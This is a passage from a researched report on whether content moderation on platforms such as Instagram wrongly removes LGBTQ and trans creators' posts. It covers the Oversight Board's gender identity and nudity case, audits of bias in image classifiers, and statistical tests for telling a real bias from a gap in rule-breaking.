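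Any error rate can also go out of date when a company changes its software. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent Wikipedia articles on social issues to OpenAI's moderation filter and asked several language models to repeat the articles. In September 2025, GPT-5 refused to repeat pages about abortion that it had repeated in August, although OpenAI had announced no policy change.

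GPT-5's refusals to repeat encyclopedia articles are weak evidence of how it would moderate queer creators, because judging a user's post is a different task. OpenAI's moderation filter is more relevant, since platforms can use it on their users' posts. The version offered in July 2024 flagged 0.3% of the articles, while its replacement flagged 2.4% of the same articles, mostly for violence. Dai and colleagues do not report a separate rate for the LGBTQ articles, but a platform that moved to the new version could not assume that the error rates from 2024 still applied.

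## Why are images of trans and queer people classed as nudity?

Platforms that ban female nipples but not male ones have to decide the sex of the person in a picture before applying the rule. That is often hard with trans and non-binary people, and Meta's moderators have disagreed about the same photograph. Several image classifiers have also rated harmless pictures of women as sexual far more often than harmless pictures of men. They may make the same mistake with anyone who looks feminine, but there is very little direct evidence about trans people, same-sex couples or drag performers.

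### Two photographs and a fundraiser

The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) describes in unusual detail how such a rule works in practice. An American couple, both trans and non-binary, posted two photographs on Instagram in 2021 and 2022. In one, both are bare-chested with flesh-coloured tape over their nipples. In the other, one partner is dressed while their partner, bare-chested, covers their own nipples with their hands. The captions explained that one of them would soon have surgery to create a flatter chest, and asked for donations because they had struggled to get insurance to cover it.

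Meta's software flagged the 2021 post, then rated it unlikely to break a rule and closed the case. Three users reported the post for pornography and self-harm, and moderators cleared it. After a fourth report, another moderator removed it. The software sent the 2022 post to moderators three times, and they cleared it twice before removing it. The couple appealed, but moderators upheld both removals. Meta called the removals errors and restored the posts only after the Board took up the case.

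Most of the moderators who saw these posts before the appeals judged them correctly, but each new review was another chance for a mistake. Suppose each moderator has a 10% chance of wrongly removing an acceptable post. If four moderators review it independently, the chance that at least one removes it is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

Meta removed both posts for sexual solicitation, not nudity. Its public rule covered posts that both implicitly offered or asked for sex and contained something suggestive. Internally, Meta told moderators that a link to a social media profile or a subscription site could count as the offer, and that female breasts covered by hands or objects counted as a suggestive pose. A moderator who applied this guidance literally, and took the couple for women, could mistake a surgery fundraiser for an offer of sex.

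The nudity rule allowed covered nipples, but the tape and hands the couple used to cover theirs may have led moderators to find a violation of the solicitation rule. This is the most likely explanation, though Meta could not tell the Board why its moderators had seen solicitation.

### Whose nipples are female?

Meta's public nudity rule made exceptions for breastfeeding, childbirth, protest and health, including gender confirmation surgery. Moderators also had at least 18 pieces of internal guidance about nipples and these exceptions. The table shows how the guidance quoted by the Oversight Board treated uncovered nipples.

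| Person in the picture | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Woman who is not trans | Banned, unless an exception applies |
| Trans man or non-binary person, if the post makes this clear | Allowed, whatever the size or shape of the breast |
| Trans woman who has had a breast augmentation | Banned, unless there is scarring over the nipple |
| Person who looks female, with no clear context | Treated as female |

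InternetLab (2022), a Brazilian research centre, objected in a comment to the Board that an exception for surgery seemed to leave out trans and non-binary people who had not had any. Meta's guidance did allow their pictures, but Meta did not state this in its public rule.

This leniency also depended on the moderator noticing how the person identified. If someone reposted a non-binary user's picture without the caption, a moderator following the guidance would probably treat the chest as female. The rules prohibited the same picture if a cisgender woman posted it.

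When Meta recognized trans women as women, it also applied its stricter nudity rule for women to them. 404 Media's *When Does Instagram Decide a Nipple Becomes Female* describes a project by Ada Ada Ada, a trans artist who posts self-portraits numbered by the weeks since she started hormone therapy. In 2023, more than a year into the project, Instagram removed one of the portraits for nudity. 404 Media could not establish why Instagram chose that picture, or whether a person or software had flagged it.

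Waldman, a legal scholar, writes that Instagram has also removed pictures of shirtless trans men that would have been unremarkable if the men were not trans. Those removals would be mistakes under Meta's guidance, but the instruction to treat doubtful cases as female makes them more likely.

### What the Board asked for

The Board found that neither post broke any of Meta's rules. It recommended that Meta do three things:

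- Set clear criteria for nudity that do not discriminate by sex or gender, after first assessing the effects on human rights.
- Explain publicly, with examples, what counts as an offer of sex or a suggestive pose.
- Narrow the internal guidance on solicitation to match the public rule.

The Board also concluded that the nudity policy falls disproportionately on women and LGBTQ people. Its argument about the written rule was strong, because the rule treats women differently from men, but its evidence about mistakes in enforcement was weaker. It cited the survey by Haimson and colleagues, public comments, and research by Witt, Suzor and Huggins, who found that up to 22% of the removed Instagram images of women's bodies they studied had apparently been removed by mistake. It also noted that when users appealed nudity removals between April and June 2022, Instagram restored 21% of the posts,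 but that figure covers all users.

Meta had to restore the posts, but it could reject the recommendations. Gizmodo reported at the time that Meta had to reply publicly within 60 days and had fully adopted only about 40 of the more than 130 suggestions the Board had made. Meta's policy still banned "female nipples" in June 2024, according to *Misgendered During Moderation* (Mayworm, Albert and Haimson, 2024). There is no public sign that Meta has since dropped the distinction.

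Mayworm, Albert and Haimson studied the public comments on the case. The Board received 130 and published 84. The researchers analysed 83 of those, leaving out one that two of them had written. Two of the researchers labelled three comments separately and compared their labels, and Mayworm then labelled the rest. Twenty-seven commenters said they were trans or represented a trans advocacy group. Another 42 seemed to be writing from trans experience.

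Commenters overwhelmingly objected that the policy sorted everyone into male and female and left trans users guessing which rule applied to them. Some said that a platform misgenders non-binary people when it removes images of their chests as female nudity. ACON, an Australian LGBTQ health organisation, said Meta often targeted its HIV prevention posts even though they never contained nudity or solicitation. ACON had begun to choose its wording to avoid removal.

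These comments explain the objections well but cannot show how common wrongful removals are. People with a grievance had more reason to write, and about three-quarters of the 130 comments came from the United States and Canada. The Board also withheld comments it considered abusive. Five of the published comments were openly anti-trans, and Mayworm and colleagues left them out of their themes.

Several commenters blamed automated tools that misjudge gender, and Mayworm and colleagues apply that explanation to the couple's posts. The Board's account only partly supports it. Software flagged the posts, but people removed both, and in the 2021 case they overrode a correct automated decision.

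### How software scores a picture

An image classifier uses layers of calculation to turn a grid of pixels into a list of numbers that represent visual patterns, such as a patch of skin or the line of a strap. It then combines these numbers into a score for a category such as nudity or "raciness", the name some companies give to suggestive content. Like a text filter, the software learns the patterns from labelled examples, and developers do not usually choose them.

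Image classifiers can learn a sex-based rule from their training labels. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, a guide to the company's commercial classifier, lists pictures in which "female nipples" show through sheer clothing in the same category as sex acts. It lists shirtless men in a milder "suggestive" category, along with people in underwear or swimwear and people covering their nipples with their hands. Whoever labels the training pictures has to decide which nipples are female, and a model can match those labels only by learning to tell male chests from female ones.

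The choice of training pictures matters too. Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues explain in *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* that researchers typically collect nude images from the internet or reuse existing collections. Some developers also automate the labelling. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a recent classifier trained on 100,000 synthetically labelled images in four grades, from neutral to high. If most of the explicit pictures in a collection show women, a classifier trained on it may treat long hair, make-up or a particular pose as a sign of explicit content, much as a text filter trained on insults may flag the word "gay".

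Suppose a simplified classifier combines these signs by starting every picture at −3 points and adding 1.5 for a bare torso, 2 for something resembling a bra and 1 for a feminine face. It converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the platform blocks any picture that scores above 0.7.

Sam, the invented creator, films his healed chest. He now has a beard, so his total is −1.5 and his score is 0.18. In an older clip, he has no beard and wears the compression vest that surgeons often prescribe after the operation. The vest resembles a bra and his stomach is bare, so the total is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. The platform blocks the older clip, even though he is wearing more in it.

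### Tests on women and men

Gianluca Mauro, a data scientist and journalist, found a similar effect in photos of himself. According to GIJN's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm*, a Microsoft tool gave a picture of him shirtless in long trousers a raciness score of 22%. When he put on a bra, the score rose to 97%.

Mauro and the reporter Hilke Schellmann ran hundreds of photographs of men and women through commercial tools for an investigation that The Guardian published in 2023. The Story Exchange's *New Investigation Reveals AI Tools Are Sexualizing Women's Bodies in Photos* reports that Microsoft's tool rated a picture of a pregnant woman's belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence. Mauro and Schellmann also tested pictures of clinical breast examinations from the US National Cancer Institute. Al Bawaba's *AI Algorithms Sexualize Women's Bodies* says that Google's tool gave one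 of these pictures its highest raciness score, Microsoft's rated it as sexually explicit with 82% confidence, and Amazon's classed it as explicit nudity.

The bra test is persuasive because Mauro and the rest of his outfit stayed the same. But a bra is both underwear and women's clothing, and a tool might give a high score to underwear on anyone. A picture of Mauro in men's briefs would have helped to show which of the two raised the score. The scores also came from tools that companies sell to other businesses, so they do not show what Instagram would have done with the picture.

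In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) measured the error rates of three freely available filters for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images. AI researchers use these filters to clean up image collections or block the output of image generators. The test used 22,734 photographs of people from two collections and treated them all as acceptable, so every flag counted as a false positive. Annotators had recorded whether the people looked like women or men.

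| Filter | Web images, women | Web images, men | Everyday scenes, women | Everyday scenes, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged women in the web images 28 times as often as men. It flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people. CLIP-distance, which compares each picture with 17 undisclosed concepts, had a much smaller gap between women and men, but it also flagged pictures of sausages and doughnuts.

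Leu and colleagues did not adjust for the possibility that the women in the web images were wearing less than the men or posing differently. When they looked at the flagged pictures, though, most of the women were doing ordinary things such as eating or playing sport. They also hid parts of each picture to see which ones affected the score. For CLIP-classifier, it was usually a woman's face, even in a picture where a man beside her was showing much more skin. Clothing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

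A follow-up could compare women and men showing the same amount of skin. *Bias at the End of the Score* has a suitable measure, which divides the area of bare body skin by the total area of body skin, face, clothes and hair. If the filter still flagged women more often at the same ratio, the amount of skin could not be the reason.

Newer models are not all biased in the same direction. Zawadzka and Głomb (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, used the same annotated web images to test models that can analyze a picture and give a written reason for their decision. Two were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women. The software a platform uses today may therefore not have the bias that Leu and colleagues found in 2024.

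### From women to LGBTQ people

None of these error rates was measured on a group known to be LGBTQ. The closest evidence comes from Leu and colleagues, who remark that a significant portion of the few men flagged by mistake looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. They conclude that feminine traits alone can trigger a filter.

That is plausible, but checking it requires knowing what share of the men in the web images looked feminine, which Leu and colleagues do not report. CLIP-classifier flagged about 47 of the 7,069 men. Suppose ten of those 47 looked feminine. If 2% of all the men did, the filter wrongly flagged about 7% of feminine-looking men and 0.5% of the others. If the share was 20%, the two rates would be almost the same.

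If femininity raises scores, the software would make more mistakes on images of drag queens, many trans women, and trans men it classes as women. It would make no more mistakes on a gay man with a beard than on a straight man with one. Lesbians would face the same higher error rate as other women, and a picture of two women might be at more risk than a picture of one. These predictions extend findings about women to LGBTQ people and have not been tested directly.

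No published audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure error rates on images of trans people, same-sex couples or drag performers. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in subject. It describes a workshop where four queer participants with technical backgrounds spent 30 minutes analysing a hypothetical filter for sexually explicit images. The participants thought the most important decision was who defines "sexually explicit", and worried that such filters would flag drag performers and trans creators regardless of context. They tested no images, and Pranav and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept.

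Image generators provide some indirect evidence. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) found that OpenAI's DALL·E 2 refused some requests for a portrait of a smiling trans person stroking a dog, but accepted the same request for a "man", "woman" or "person". It also refused some requests for a "cisgender" person, so the word "stroking" alongside any mention of whether someone is trans or cisgender may have triggered the refusals. The filter screened written requests, so these results don't show how software scores photographs of trans people.

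A direct test on couples would not be difficult. A researcher could photograph two men and two women in the same kiss in every pairing, with the same clothes and light, and compare the scores. The researcher could also photograph drag performers in and out of costume with the same amount of skin showing.

### Should the rule depend on sex?

Meta told the Board that it restricts nudity to keep out images shared without consent, to protect minors when a person's age is unclear, and because some users are sensitive to nudity. Consent is the strongest reason for treating women's chests differently. The Board cites surveys in which women made up 90% of the people whose intimate images were shared without consent. A moderator usually cannot tell from a photograph whether the woman in it agreed to its publication. A general ban removes images shared without consent before the woman has to find them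 and complain.

The opposing argument is that the harm comes from the lack of consent, so the rule should address that directly. Meta already has a separate policy on sexual exploitation of adults, and software that stops known images from being posted again. But that software cannot recognise an image nobody has reported yet. The disagreement depends partly on how many non-consensual images the nudity ban catches before the victim reports them. Meta is in a much better position than outsiders to estimate that number.

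Local norms are a weaker justification for a single worldwide rule. Many societies treat women's bare chests as indecent, but in some communities women traditionally go bare-chested. Meta told the Oversight Board that its policy was not ultimately based on public morals, because standards differ too much between cultures.

Advertisers and app stores give platforms a commercial reason to limit nudity, though Meta cited neither in the reasons the Board reports. Tumblr's 2018 ban came after Apple removed the app from its store, but the immediate cause of the removal was child abuse images, so the case is poor evidence that Apple would object to a bare chest. The Board accepted that Meta may have a legitimate interest in limiting pornography, but thought Meta could do so without treating users differently by sex.

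The Board's members disagreed on the remedy. Some wanted a nudity rule that ignores sex and gender. Others agreed in principle but doubted that Meta could control non-consensual images without a sex-based rule. A third group thought that human rights law allows such distinctions if they are reasonable and serve a legitimate aim, and that removing them could do harm.

People who commented on the case were also divided. Some wanted Meta to keep the existing rule and explain it better, with definitions and examples. That would have helped the couple, whose posts had not broken the rules, but moderators would still have to judge gender from a picture and a caption.

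Other commenters wanted neutral wording. ACON suggested referring to developed breast or chest tissue instead of male and female bodies. This would avoid calling a non-binary person female, but it could leave some trans users worse off. Meta's internal guidance allowed non-binary people to show their nipples regardless of breast size, and a rule based on tissue alone would remove that permission.

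Others wanted Meta to treat all bare chests the same, and one commenter said it should either allow them all or ban them all. Under either rule, moderators would not have to guess anyone's sex, but a total ban would also remove Sam's surgery video unless Meta kept a medical exception.

The Board suggested that Meta could make more use of warning screens, age limits and settings that let users avoid nudity. These would keep more pictures online but hide some of them from trans teenagers looking for information about surgery. The Board also suggested judging whether a picture is sexual from its context, regardless of the body it shows. Software that examines only the image may be unable to do this. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers and found that they had difficulty distinguishing artistic nudes from pornography using the image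 alone, even after further training. The study proposes analyzing text along with the image, which could help with a surgery photograph if the caption explains what it shows.

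## When does a gap in removal rates show bias?

Faulty filters and rules that depend on sex are both reasons to expect LGBTQ creators to lose more posts than other creators. But a gap could also arise because one group breaks the rules more often. Fairly simple arithmetic can separate these explanations, though it requires data that platforms rarely release.

### One gap, two causes

On a hypothetical platform, trans creators as a group upload 100,000 posts, and so do other creators. A filter catches 90% of the posts that break the nudity rule. Among other creators, 2% of posts break the rule, and the filter wrongly removes 1% of the acceptable ones. It therefore removes 1,800 of their posts that broke the rule and 980 that did not, or 2,780 in total.

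Trans creators lose a larger share of their posts than that, and the table shows two possible reasons. Either 5% of their posts break the rule and the filter is as accurate for their posts as for anyone else's, or they break the rule no more often than others but the filter wrongly removes 3% of their acceptable posts.

| | Other creators | Trans creators, if they break the rule more | Trans creators, if the filter errs more |
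|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Of those, removed | 1,800 | 4,500 | 1,800 |
| Acceptable posts | 98,000 | 95,000 | 98,000 |
| Of those, removed | 980 | 950 | 2,940 |
| All removals | 2,780 | 5,450 | 4,740 |

An outsider would see at most the bottom row. Trans creators lose 96% more posts than others if they break the rule more, and 71% more if the filter errs more. A campaigner could present either figure as proof of bias, and the company could blame either on bad behaviour. In the survey by Haimson and colleagues, trans people reported more removals than others, but this doesn't show whether they broke the rules more or moderation made more errors on their posts.

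Statisticians call a comparison of decision rates a benchmark test. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains the test's weakness with bank loans. A bank may lend less often to one group because it is prejudiced or because that group's applicants are less creditworthy, and the lending rates look the same either way.

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American presidential election. Users estimated to be conservative were substantially more likely to be suspended. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, conservatives also shared more misinformation. A neutral policy could therefore have produced the gap, but a biased one could have too.

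### Checking the removed posts

Careful reviewers can distinguish the two explanations by looking at the removed posts again. They find that 35% of other creators' 2,780 removed posts were acceptable. The share for trans creators is 17% if trans creators break the rule more often, and 62% if the filter makes more mistakes on their posts.

One way to check for bias is an outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for lending. If minority borrowers repay their loans more reliably than other borrowers, the bank may be accepting only exceptionally good applicants from that minority. In moderation, the equivalent of a repaid loan is a removal that reviewers uphold. If they uphold a smaller share of removals for trans creators than for other creators, the platform seems to be removing trans creators' posts on weaker evidence.

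The test gives the right answer for 62% against 35%, but a badly wrong one for 17% against 35%. In the second case, it suggests a bias against creators who are not trans, even though the filter wrongly removes exactly 1% of each group's acceptable posts. The 950 mistaken removals of trans creators' posts are a smaller share of that group's removals only because the filter also correctly removed 4,500 of their posts.

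This problem is called infra-marginality. Whether a platform treats two groups alike depends on the marginal post, the one that only just gets removed, but the outcome test averages over every removed post, including the blatant ones. In a policing example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search any driver who is at least 10% likely to be carrying something illegal. White drivers are either 1% or 75% likely to be carrying it, and Black drivers either 1% or 50%. Searches of white drivers therefore succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50%, so the test suggests that the police are biased against Black drivers, although the officers applied the same 10% threshold to everyone.

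The invented filter could work in the same way. Suppose it removes any post, from either group, that is more likely than not to break the rule, and the posts it removes are either borderline (60% likely to break it) or blatant (95%). This would fit the figures for equal error rates if other creators lost about 2,400 borderline posts and 380 blatant ones, while trans creators lost about 1,940 borderline posts and 3,510 blatant ones.

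*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of bias on LinkedIn, argues that a difference in average outcomes cannot show whether a decision rule is fair, because the groups' underlying distributions may differ and often cannot be observed.

If the platform discloses how many posts each group uploaded, researchers can easily distinguish the two explanations by dividing wrongful removals by acceptable posts instead of by all removals. This false positive rate is 1% for both groups if trans creators break the rule more often. If the filter instead makes more errors on trans creators' posts, the rate is 3% for them and 1% for other creators. Counting the acceptable posts exactly would mean judging all 200,000, but nearly all posts are acceptable, so total uploads are a good substitute. Per 100,000 uploads, other creators wrongly lose 980 posts, while trans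 creators wrongly lose 950 in the first case and 2,940 in the second.

### More mistakes, or a double standard?

A false positive rate three times as high for trans creators as for other creators is worth fixing, but it doesn't show that the platform held trans creators to a stricter standard. The platform may have applied the same standard to everyone and had more trouble judging trans creators' posts.

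Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine the two older tests for a double standard. They infer discrimination only if a group gets the unwelcome decision more often and those decisions are correct less often. If the filter makes more mistakes on trans creators' posts, both conditions hold, since trans creators lose more posts and reviewers uphold only 38% of the removals, compared with 65% for others. If trans creators instead break the rule more often, they still lose more posts, but reviewers uphold 83% of the removals, so the combined test is inconclusive.

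Gaebler and Goel tried the combined test on 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies. It suggested that 33 of the agencies discriminated against Black people when deciding whom to search. The outcome test alone suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which contradicts most other research on the subject.

They also prove that the combined test is right whenever the two groups' risks follow a certain pattern, which they expect to hold if the groups are about equally hard to judge. Trans creators may well not be as easy to judge as others, because a photograph of a healed chest can look a lot like one that breaks a nudity rule, and a reclaimed slur looks exactly like an insult. Simoiu and colleagues show how the test can fail by constructing two situations in which the police search one group more often (71% against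 64%) but find something in a smaller share of those searches (39% against 44%). In one situation the police are stricter with that group, as one would infer from the figures, but in the other they are stricter with the other group, whose innocent members are easier to recognise.

When a filter makes more mistakes on trans creators' posts, the figures are firm evidence of unequal error rates but weaker evidence of a double standard. The difference may not matter to a creator whose surgery video was removed, but it affects how to fix the filter. If the platform uses a lower removal threshold for trans creators, it can raise that threshold, but if their posts are harder to judge, the filter needs more information, such as the caption. The company may still be at fault in the second case. Gaebler and Goel suggest asking whether a decision-maker who finds one group much harder to judge has ignored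 useful evidence, as lenders did when they overlooked signs that minority applicants were creditworthy.

### Who says which removals were wrong?

All of this assumes that the reviewers are right. Suppose they share the filter's bias and uphold 2,000 of its 2,940 wrongful removals of trans creators' posts. They would then count only 940 mistakes per 100,000 uploads, slightly fewer than the 980 for other creators. The results would no longer show the filter's bias, and trans creators would seem to have broken the rule more often.

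People disagree about what platforms should remove. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used the judgments of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Shown the same comments, lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents wanted to remove 33% and other respondents 31%, after adjusting for age, education, politics and other traits. The difference is small and gives no sign that queer reviewers would be more lenient.

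But the makeup of a review team mattered more than that average suggests. Chen and Lee simulated 20-person teams drawn from their respondents and let one member decide on each comment. When hardly anyone on the team was lesbian, gay or bisexual, moderation removed 18% of the toxicity that other users perceived but only 10% of what lesbian, gay and bisexual users perceived. The gap closed when lesbian, gay and bisexual reviewers made up roughly 40% of the team. The simulation doesn't cover the removal of acceptable posts, only abuse that stays up, and it has no separate figures for trans people. It is still a good reason to report who the reviewers were and how much they disagreed.

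Reviewers may also defer to the software. A study can limit this by mixing removed posts with posts that stayed up and not telling reviewers which are which.

### When the rule is the problem

A perfect filter can still produce a gap. Imagine that the platform also bans any picture of surgical scars on a bare chest, and that its filter now makes no mistakes. Each group uploads 2,000 posts that break other parts of the nudity rule. Trans creators also upload 3,000 pictures of scars, and other creators, mostly heart patients, upload 100. The platform removes 5,000 posts by trans creators and 2,100 by others.

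The platform's false positive rate is zero for everyone, and a reviewer who follows the rulebook will uphold every removal. An auditor who looked only for errors would find nothing wrong. For the same reason, that auditor would have missed the bias in TikTok's leaked rules for Turkey.

Statistical adjustment can hide an unequal rule, as adjusting for controversial topics could hide bias in the British TikTok survey. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) discusses the same problem in redlining, where lenders discriminate by race through the neighbourhoods they choose. An analysis comparing only applicants from the same neighbourhood would show no discrimination.

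Reviewers can more usefully judge the removed posts twice, once under the actual rule and once under a proposed replacement. If the replacement permitted scars, 3,000 of the trans creators' removals and 100 of the other creators' would no longer be justified. This comparison measures how much of the gap comes from the rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is unjust.

A rule may be unequal in ways its written text doesn't show. Participants in the workshop run by Pranav and colleagues argued that moderation systems can build in assumptions that link queerness with sexual deviancy. If the people labelling a filter's training pictures call two men kissing "suggestive" and a man and a woman kissing "neutral", the filter can be unfair even if it passes every test against those labels.

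### Complaints and restored accounts

Complaint counts are even less informative than removal rates because they have no denominator. In 2026 Repro Uncensored collected well over a hundred reports of censored accounts in one month. Converting that count to a rate would require knowing how many similar accounts existed. A hundred wrongful suspensions would be 1% of 10,000 LGBTQ and sexual-health accounts, but 0.01% of a million. To check for bias, one would then need to compare that rate with the rate for accounts that have nothing to do with sex or LGBTQ people.

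Many non-LGBTQ creators had accounts suspended too. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers before Meta flagged its accounts for fraud and deception. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. That number can't be used to estimate the removal rate for non-LGBTQ creators, because people can sign without having lost an account and some signatories are presumably LGBTQ.

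Counting only restored accounts can leave out wrongful removals that nobody reviewed, though it seems more rigorous because the company has in effect conceded each case. Getting somebody to review a case can be difficult. Ströbele Romero, the founder of the Hamburg artists' platform PRAZZLE Arts, paid for Instagram and Facebook subscriptions that promise access to human support. She reports that she reached a person only once, and that person could not help.

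Suppose Meta wrongly suspended the accounts of 200 gay bars and 200 straight bars. Campaigners and journalists helped half of the gay bars get a proper review, but only a tenth of the straight bars got one. Meta would restore 100 gay bars and 20 straight ones, so it would admit five times as many errors about gay bars even though it had made the same number about each group. If gay bars had worse access to reviews, the count of admitted errors could instead hide a real disparity.

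Meta says that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that language models were handling about half of review requests by June 2026. A 13% improvement overall could still leave one group worse off. For example, if human reviewers made 1,000 mistakes, 50 of them about LGBTQ users, the new tools could make 870 mistakes, 100 of them about LGBTQ users. The total would fall by 13% while mistakes about LGBTQ users doubled.

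A study of Community Notes, the system on X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts, shows how to account for how much each group posts. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that posts by Republicans received 2.3 times as many notes rated helpful by users of differing views as posts by Democrats did. To check whether Republicans simply wrote more posts, they drew a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the" and found that Democrats had written more of them.

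Renault and colleagues also reported that 10.4% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts were later rated helpful, compared with 6.8% on Democrats' posts. Users therefore flagged Republicans more often and were right more often, which is the same pattern as in the invented example where trans creators break the rule more often. This comparison was possible because X publishes its notes, but no large platform publishes the posts it removes.

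### How many posts would a study need?

Fewer than one might think. Researchers usually want a study that would detect a real gap four times out of five (80% power) and raise a false alarm only one time in twenty if there is no gap (the 5% level). The number of posts needed from each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and 7.84 reflects the chosen power and level. If the filter errs more about trans creators, the removal rates are 2.78% and 4.74%, and the formula gives about 1,470 posts per group. The researchers would expect to see about 41 removals in one sample and 70 in the other.

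Comparing removal rates can establish a gap but not its cause. To detect a difference between false positive rates (the share of acceptable posts wrongly removed) of 1% and 3%, researchers would need about 765 acceptable posts from each group, and someone would have to judge every post to identify the acceptable ones. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 1% versus 1.5%, would take about 7,700 from each group.

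The formula also treats posts as independent, but posts by the same person are not. If the researchers took ten posts from each creator, and the filter's decisions about one person's posts were even slightly correlated (0.1), they would need about 2,800 posts per group instead of 1,470.

Collecting the posts is harder than calculating the rates, because outsiders have to record posts before the platform removes them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) recorded a representative sample of tweets. Annotators labelled them, and a later check found that 20.4% of the hateful tweets were no longer available. Users may have deleted some of these themselves, but Twitter was certainly responsible for the 8.6% of hateful tweets that disappeared because it had suspended the accounts. A study of trans creators could use the same method, but it would miss any posts that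 a filter blocked at upload. Shukla and colleagues avoided both problems on Twitch by sending labelled messages themselves.

The account is the natural unit for studying the Instagram suspensions. Researchers could take a directory of bars, note which have an Instagram page, and check those pages for a year. If 2% of straight bars and 6% of gay bars lost their pages, about 370 bars of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would also have to ask the owners whether Meta suspended the page or they closed it themselves.

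### Studying people who may need to hide

Many people do not make their sexual orientation or gender identity public, and platforms seldom record either. Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) explain why this data is so often missing in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*. Sometimes nobody thought to ask, and sometimes asking would be illegal or would put people in danger. Both characteristics can also change over a person's life and mean different things in different places, so some people do not fit any category on a form. Yet most methods for checking whether software is fair assume that the researcher already knows who belongs to which group.

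The safest way to learn which users are LGBTQ is to ask them or use what they say on their profiles. Tomasev and colleagues warn that this may capture only a fraction of the community. Counting the rest in the comparison group barely changes that group's rate. If 2% of users are trans and half of them say so, the other half make up only about 1% of the comparison group. With false positive rates of 3% for trans users and 1% for others, the comparison group's rate would be 1.02%. A bigger problem is that openly trans creators are not typical of trans people. They may post more about being trans and attract more hostile reports, so the result would not apply to trans people who are less open. Gathering even public statements into a list also makes them more dangerous to the people who made them.

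Hashtags are easier to collect, because a researcher can take every post tagged #trans without asking creators about their identity. But the tag describes the post, not its author, so the sample misses a trans baker's videos about bread and includes posts by parents, allies and people who use the tag to be abusive. If 30% of the acceptable posts under the tag came from people who are not trans, and those posts had the same 1% false positive rate as other people's, the measured rate would be 2.4% instead of 3%. The sample would also miss creators who write "tr@ns" to avoid moderation. Hashtags are therefore better suited to studying whether a platform penalises a subject than whether it penalises a group of people. Tomasev and colleagues also caution that stand-ins for identity can introduce harmful stereotypes.

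The third option is to have software guess which group each user belongs to. Renault and colleagues inferred users' politics partly from which politicians they followed, and kept only users on whom at least two of three methods agreed. Guessing is much less reliable for a small group. On a site with 100,000 users, of whom 2,000 are trans, a tool that classified 90% of trans users and 90% of everyone else correctly would label 1,800 trans users correctly and 9,800 other users as trans by mistake. Only about 16% of the users labeled trans would actually be trans. The measured false positive rate for the "trans" group would be about 1.3%, and an auditor might conclude that a filter with a threefold bias was nearly fair.

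A more accurate tool for guessing which creators are LGBTQ would make studies of removal rates more reliable, but it would also be more dangerous if used to persecute people. In 2017, Stanford researchers reported high accuracy for a model, trained on 35,326 images, that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Critics have since found serious flaws in that research. Tomasev and colleagues still think accurate tools are plausible, particularly ones that use records of what people do online, and they point out that authorities in some countries already use social media and dating apps to find and entrap queer people. A list of people guessed to be trans could ruin their lives even if the guesses were wrong.

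Some methods don't require a list of which users are LGBTQ. Swapping "gay" for "straight" in a test sentence, for example, reveals a filter's bias. Tomasev and colleagues also describe training methods that reduce a system's errors for whichever group it serves worst, without data on who belongs to it. They say these methods need more research, and the group the software picks out may have nothing to do with being LGBTQ.

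For studies of real people's posts, the least risky design is probably to recruit volunteers who agree to say whether they are LGBTQ, keep their answers from the platform, and publish only totals. Even then, if researchers report that a study had two trans participants in a small town and that both had posts about their surgery removed, neighbours may be able to work out who they are.

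## How can outsiders test whether a feed holds LGBTQ videos back?

Removal rates don't cover videos that stay online but reach hardly anyone. Outsiders can test whether a feed is holding such videos back, and researchers have recently tried several methods with political videos on TikTok. None of their studies covered LGBTQ videos, but the same methods would work for them, and researchers could make the same mistakes.

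### How ranking can cut reach without a rule

Suppose a platform shows each new video to 1,000 people and recommends it more widely only if at least 35% of them watch to the end. (This threshold is invented, and real recommenders use many more signals.) Sam, the invented creator, uploads the surgery video. Of the first 1,000 viewers, 100 are interested in the subject and 60% of them finish the video, but only 25% of the other 900 do. That makes 60 + 225 = 285 people, or 28.5%, so the platform stops recommending it. A recipe video that 36% of viewers finish is recommended more widely.

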